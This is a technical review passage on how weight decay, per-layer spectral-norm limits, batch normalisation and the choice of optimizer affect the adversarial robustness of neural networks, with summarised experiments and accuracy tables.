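Weight decay affects the gradient only indirectly, because it shrinks each layer's weights separately, while the gradient depends on the product of the layers' weights and on which units are active. The gradient norm can't exceed the product of the layers' spectral norms, where the spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. This limit may be far above the actual gradient norm near real images. When Roth and colleagues penalised the spectral norms of the layers in a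 seven-layer network, its sensitivity to small changes around the data was almost the same as an ordinary network's. Adversarial training and a penalty on the sensitivity measured at the training images both reduced this sensitivity substantially.

Rescaling the weights of a trained network does not make it harder to fool, just as it does not for a linear classifier. Galloway and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that in a ReLU network with l layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by a positive constant c multiplies the scores by c^l. Halving all the weights of a four-layer network therefore divides its scores by 16 without changing any prediction. The total weight norm is even less informative about robustness than in the linear case, because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 can change the norm but leaves the scores the same.

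### LeNet and maxout networks on MNIST

Tanay and Griffin tested weight decay on LeNet, a small convolutional network that slides the same small filters across the whole image. They trained it to recognise all ten MNIST digits, first with a weight decay of 0.0001 and then with 0.1, changing nothing else. The stronger decay lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. It also produced much smaller weights and smoother filters, some of which were clean edge detectors.

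Before the attack, the scores of both networks were rescaled to give a median confidence of 95% on the test set. Without this step, the network with smaller weights might have looked harder to fool just because its scores were smaller. The attack altered one random image of each digit until the network labelled it as the next digit with 95% confidence. The network with stronger weight decay needed perturbations with larger Euclidean norms, and the changes made more sense to a human.

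That result is encouraging, but it comes from ten images and one network per setting, and it includes no error rates under attack. The clean accuracy also suggests that a weight decay of 0.0001 was too weak for this network even without an adversary.

Earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues had less success with an L1 penalty on a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. With a coefficient of 0.0025, training got stuck at more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but had no regularizing benefit. Galloway and colleagues object that this was a single trial with a penalty on only the first layer. The original paper doesn't report the network's depth or training time, or make clear whether adversarial training was used at the same time. The two results are compatible, since the experiments used different penalties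 on different networks.

Tanay and Griffin don't expect the LeNet result to extend very far. In their experience, weight decay helps less as models become more nonlinear. They think this limitation may be superficial, and suggest paying more attention to the scale of the scores during training. But they also think strong nonlinearity might be a fundamental obstacle, because weight decay only protects against attacks that follow the local linear approximation.

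### A small network against a large one on CIFAR-10

Galloway and colleagues then tested a four-layer convolutional network with about 185,000 parameters on CIFAR-10. They compared it with a 32-layer network that has about 250 times as many parameters and that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples.

According to the training procedure described in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, the small network also trained on adversarial examples after the first 50 of 250 passes through the data, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the two methods. The effect of weight decay is easier to see by comparing two versions of the small network, one with a decay of 0.001 and one without. When an iterative attack could change each pixel by fewer than 16 of 255 brightness levels, weight decay usually raised accuracy by three to six percentage points. Beyond 16 levels, the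 version without decay did better, but accuracy had already fallen to about 15%.

The large network was more accurate under small changes to every pixel, the kind of change it had been trained against. The small network overtook it only when pixels could change by more than 40 levels, five times the usual limit of 8 for this dataset. When the researchers randomly swapped 26% of the pixels, the small network classified 63% of images correctly, compared with 32% for the large network and 15% for a large network without adversarial training. But random swaps are a weak attack. In a test on 100 images, a targeted attack that could change up to 1% of the pixel values succeeded 27% of the time against the small network and 28% against the large one.

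### Why batch normalisation weakens the link

The small network had no batch normalisation, but many deep networks use it to make training faster and more stable. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean from the values a unit receives across a batch of training images and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns separately.

Suppose a unit receives the values 1, 3 and 5 for three images. Batch normalisation turns these into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the weights leading into the unit become ten times larger, the values become 10, 30 and 50, but the normalised values stay the same. The size of these weights therefore has no effect on the scores, and shrinking them can't increase the influence of correctly classified images on the loss. This may partly explain why penalising spectral norms helped so little in Roth and colleagues' experiments,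 which used networks with batch normalisation.

Few networks normalise every layer, however. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, say that weight decay still scales the loss in such networks, though to a lesser degree. They tested this on MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, using a network with two hidden layers and normalising at most one of them. The attack could shift each pixel by up to 0.1:

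| Weight decay | Batch normalisation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 98.2% | 53.2% |
| None | Yes | 98.2% | 8.6% |
| 0.01 | No | 97.6% | 87.9% |
| 0.01 | Yes | 96.2% | 66.2% |

Weight decay helped a lot in both cases, presumably because the other layers still set the scale of the scores. The normalised network was still much easier to fool than the other, and weight decay reduced its clean accuracy more.

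In the same experiment, enlarging the images from 28 × 28 to 84 × 84 pixels without weight decay or normalisation reduced accuracy under attack from 67% to 48%. With weight decay, accuracy under attack was 87.9% at both 56 × 56 and 84 × 84. These results suggest that the penalty helps explain why Tanay and Griffin saw no loss of robustness when they tested a penalised linear SVM on enlarged digits.

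Batch normalisation also reduced robustness on harder tasks. In an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered accuracy under attack from 53% to 36%. The lost link between weights and scores may not be the main reason. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues argue that normalising discards information about how far apart inputs are. In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021) look for the cause of the lost robustness in the features the network learns to use.

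### Adaptive weight decay within adversarial training

The largest gains from weight decay in deep networks come from combining it with adversarial training. Networks trained on adversarial examples often become less robust to attacks on new images late in training, even while they keep improving on the training set. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2023), found that a weak fixed weight decay doesn't prevent this robust overfitting, while a strong one prevents it but stops the network from fitting the data.

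Their method adjusts the decay at every step. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights w, the decay coefficient is

λ = a‖g‖/‖w‖,

where a is a constant. The pull of the decay on the weights has length λ‖w‖, so it is always a times as strong as the pull of the loss. With a = 0.022, which they used for CIFAR-10, it is 2.2% as strong.

They compared this with the best fixed decay they could find, trying up to twice as many values for the fixed version. All the networks below trained on adversarial examples, and the attack was AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel:

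| Dataset | Weight norm, fixed | Weight norm, adaptive | Robust accuracy, fixed | Robust accuracy, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.6 | 7.1 | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.3 | 13.4 | 22.5% | 27.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 102.1 | 5.4 | 44.2% | 47.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 14.4 | 9.1 | 78.7% | 79.2% |

Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.3% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10. But the smaller weights may not be the reason these networks became more robust. The CIFAR networks were WideResNets, which normally contain batch normalisation, so much of the fall in the norm may have no effect on the scores. The adaptive method also changes when the decay acts during training. Ghiasi and colleagues say only that the smaller norms might contribute to the reduced overfitting.

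### Limits on each layer since 2025

More recent work often directly limits the spectral norm of each layer to keep the network's Lipschitz bound small. This bound is an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) compares two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, both with a clean accuracy of about 45%. One was trained with AdamW, a common algorithm, and ordinary weight decay, and had a Lipschitz bound of 7,619. The other was trained with Muon, a newer algorithm, and a cap on the norm of each layer's weights, and had a bound of 15.2. In an attack on 2,000 test images, the second network's accuracy fell more slowly as the Euclidean size of the perturbations grew.

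The 500-fold difference between the bounds exaggerates the difference in robustness, because dividing a network's scores by 500 would lower its bound just as much without making it more robust. The accuracy is also low for CIFAR-10, where good networks exceed 95%. The networks differed in their training algorithm as well as their weight limits.

Tight limits are much harder to keep in large models. Newhouse and colleagues also trained language models with 145 million parameters to predict the next piece of text. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the model was right 21% of the time, compared with 39% for an unrestricted model. Matching the unrestricted model required a bound of 10^264. That bound describes the worst case, and the model's internal values stayed far below what it allows, but it is too large to guarantee anything about adversarial perturbations.

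Training with Muon and weight decay limits the spectral norm of each layer's weights. Muon adjusts each update to have a spectral norm of about 1, then multiplies it by the learning rate η. A step can therefore add at most about η to a layer's spectral norm, while weight decay with coefficient λ removes ηλ times the norm. The two balance when the norm is about 1/λ, so a norm that starts below this level can't grow past it. AdamW doesn't limit the spectral norm of its updates in this way.

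*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this ceiling that allows for small errors in the updates. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, λ was 0.0005, so the ceiling was about 2,000 per layer. With eighteen layers at that ceiling, the Lipschitz bound would be about 10^59, and the paper doesn't present the theorem as a tight guarantee of robustness.

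They then trained networks on adversarial examples with Muon, AdamW and stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels:

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8% | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1% | 42.5% | 46.7% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
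| ViT-B (transformer) | 31.0% | 12.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 34.3% | 12.9% | 31.8% |

Muon did best on the two larger convolutional networks, and SGD did best on the other three. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, SGD reached 22% accuracy under attack, Muon 19% and AdamW 8%. Yan and colleagues stress that Muon doesn't necessarily produce smaller weights than SGD. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the weight norm, though it does show that the training algorithm matters for robustness.

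Weight decay may also change how far from an input the local linear approximation holds. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) measures the density of linear regions around the data, which falls late in training as robustness improves. In a two-layer network trained on part of MNIST, the density fell earlier with stronger weight decay. But *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) cites the opposite finding by Humayun and colleagues, that weight decay delays the change, and so uses no weight decay in most of its experiments. The findings may differ because of the networks used, which could be tested by varying only depth and weight decay.
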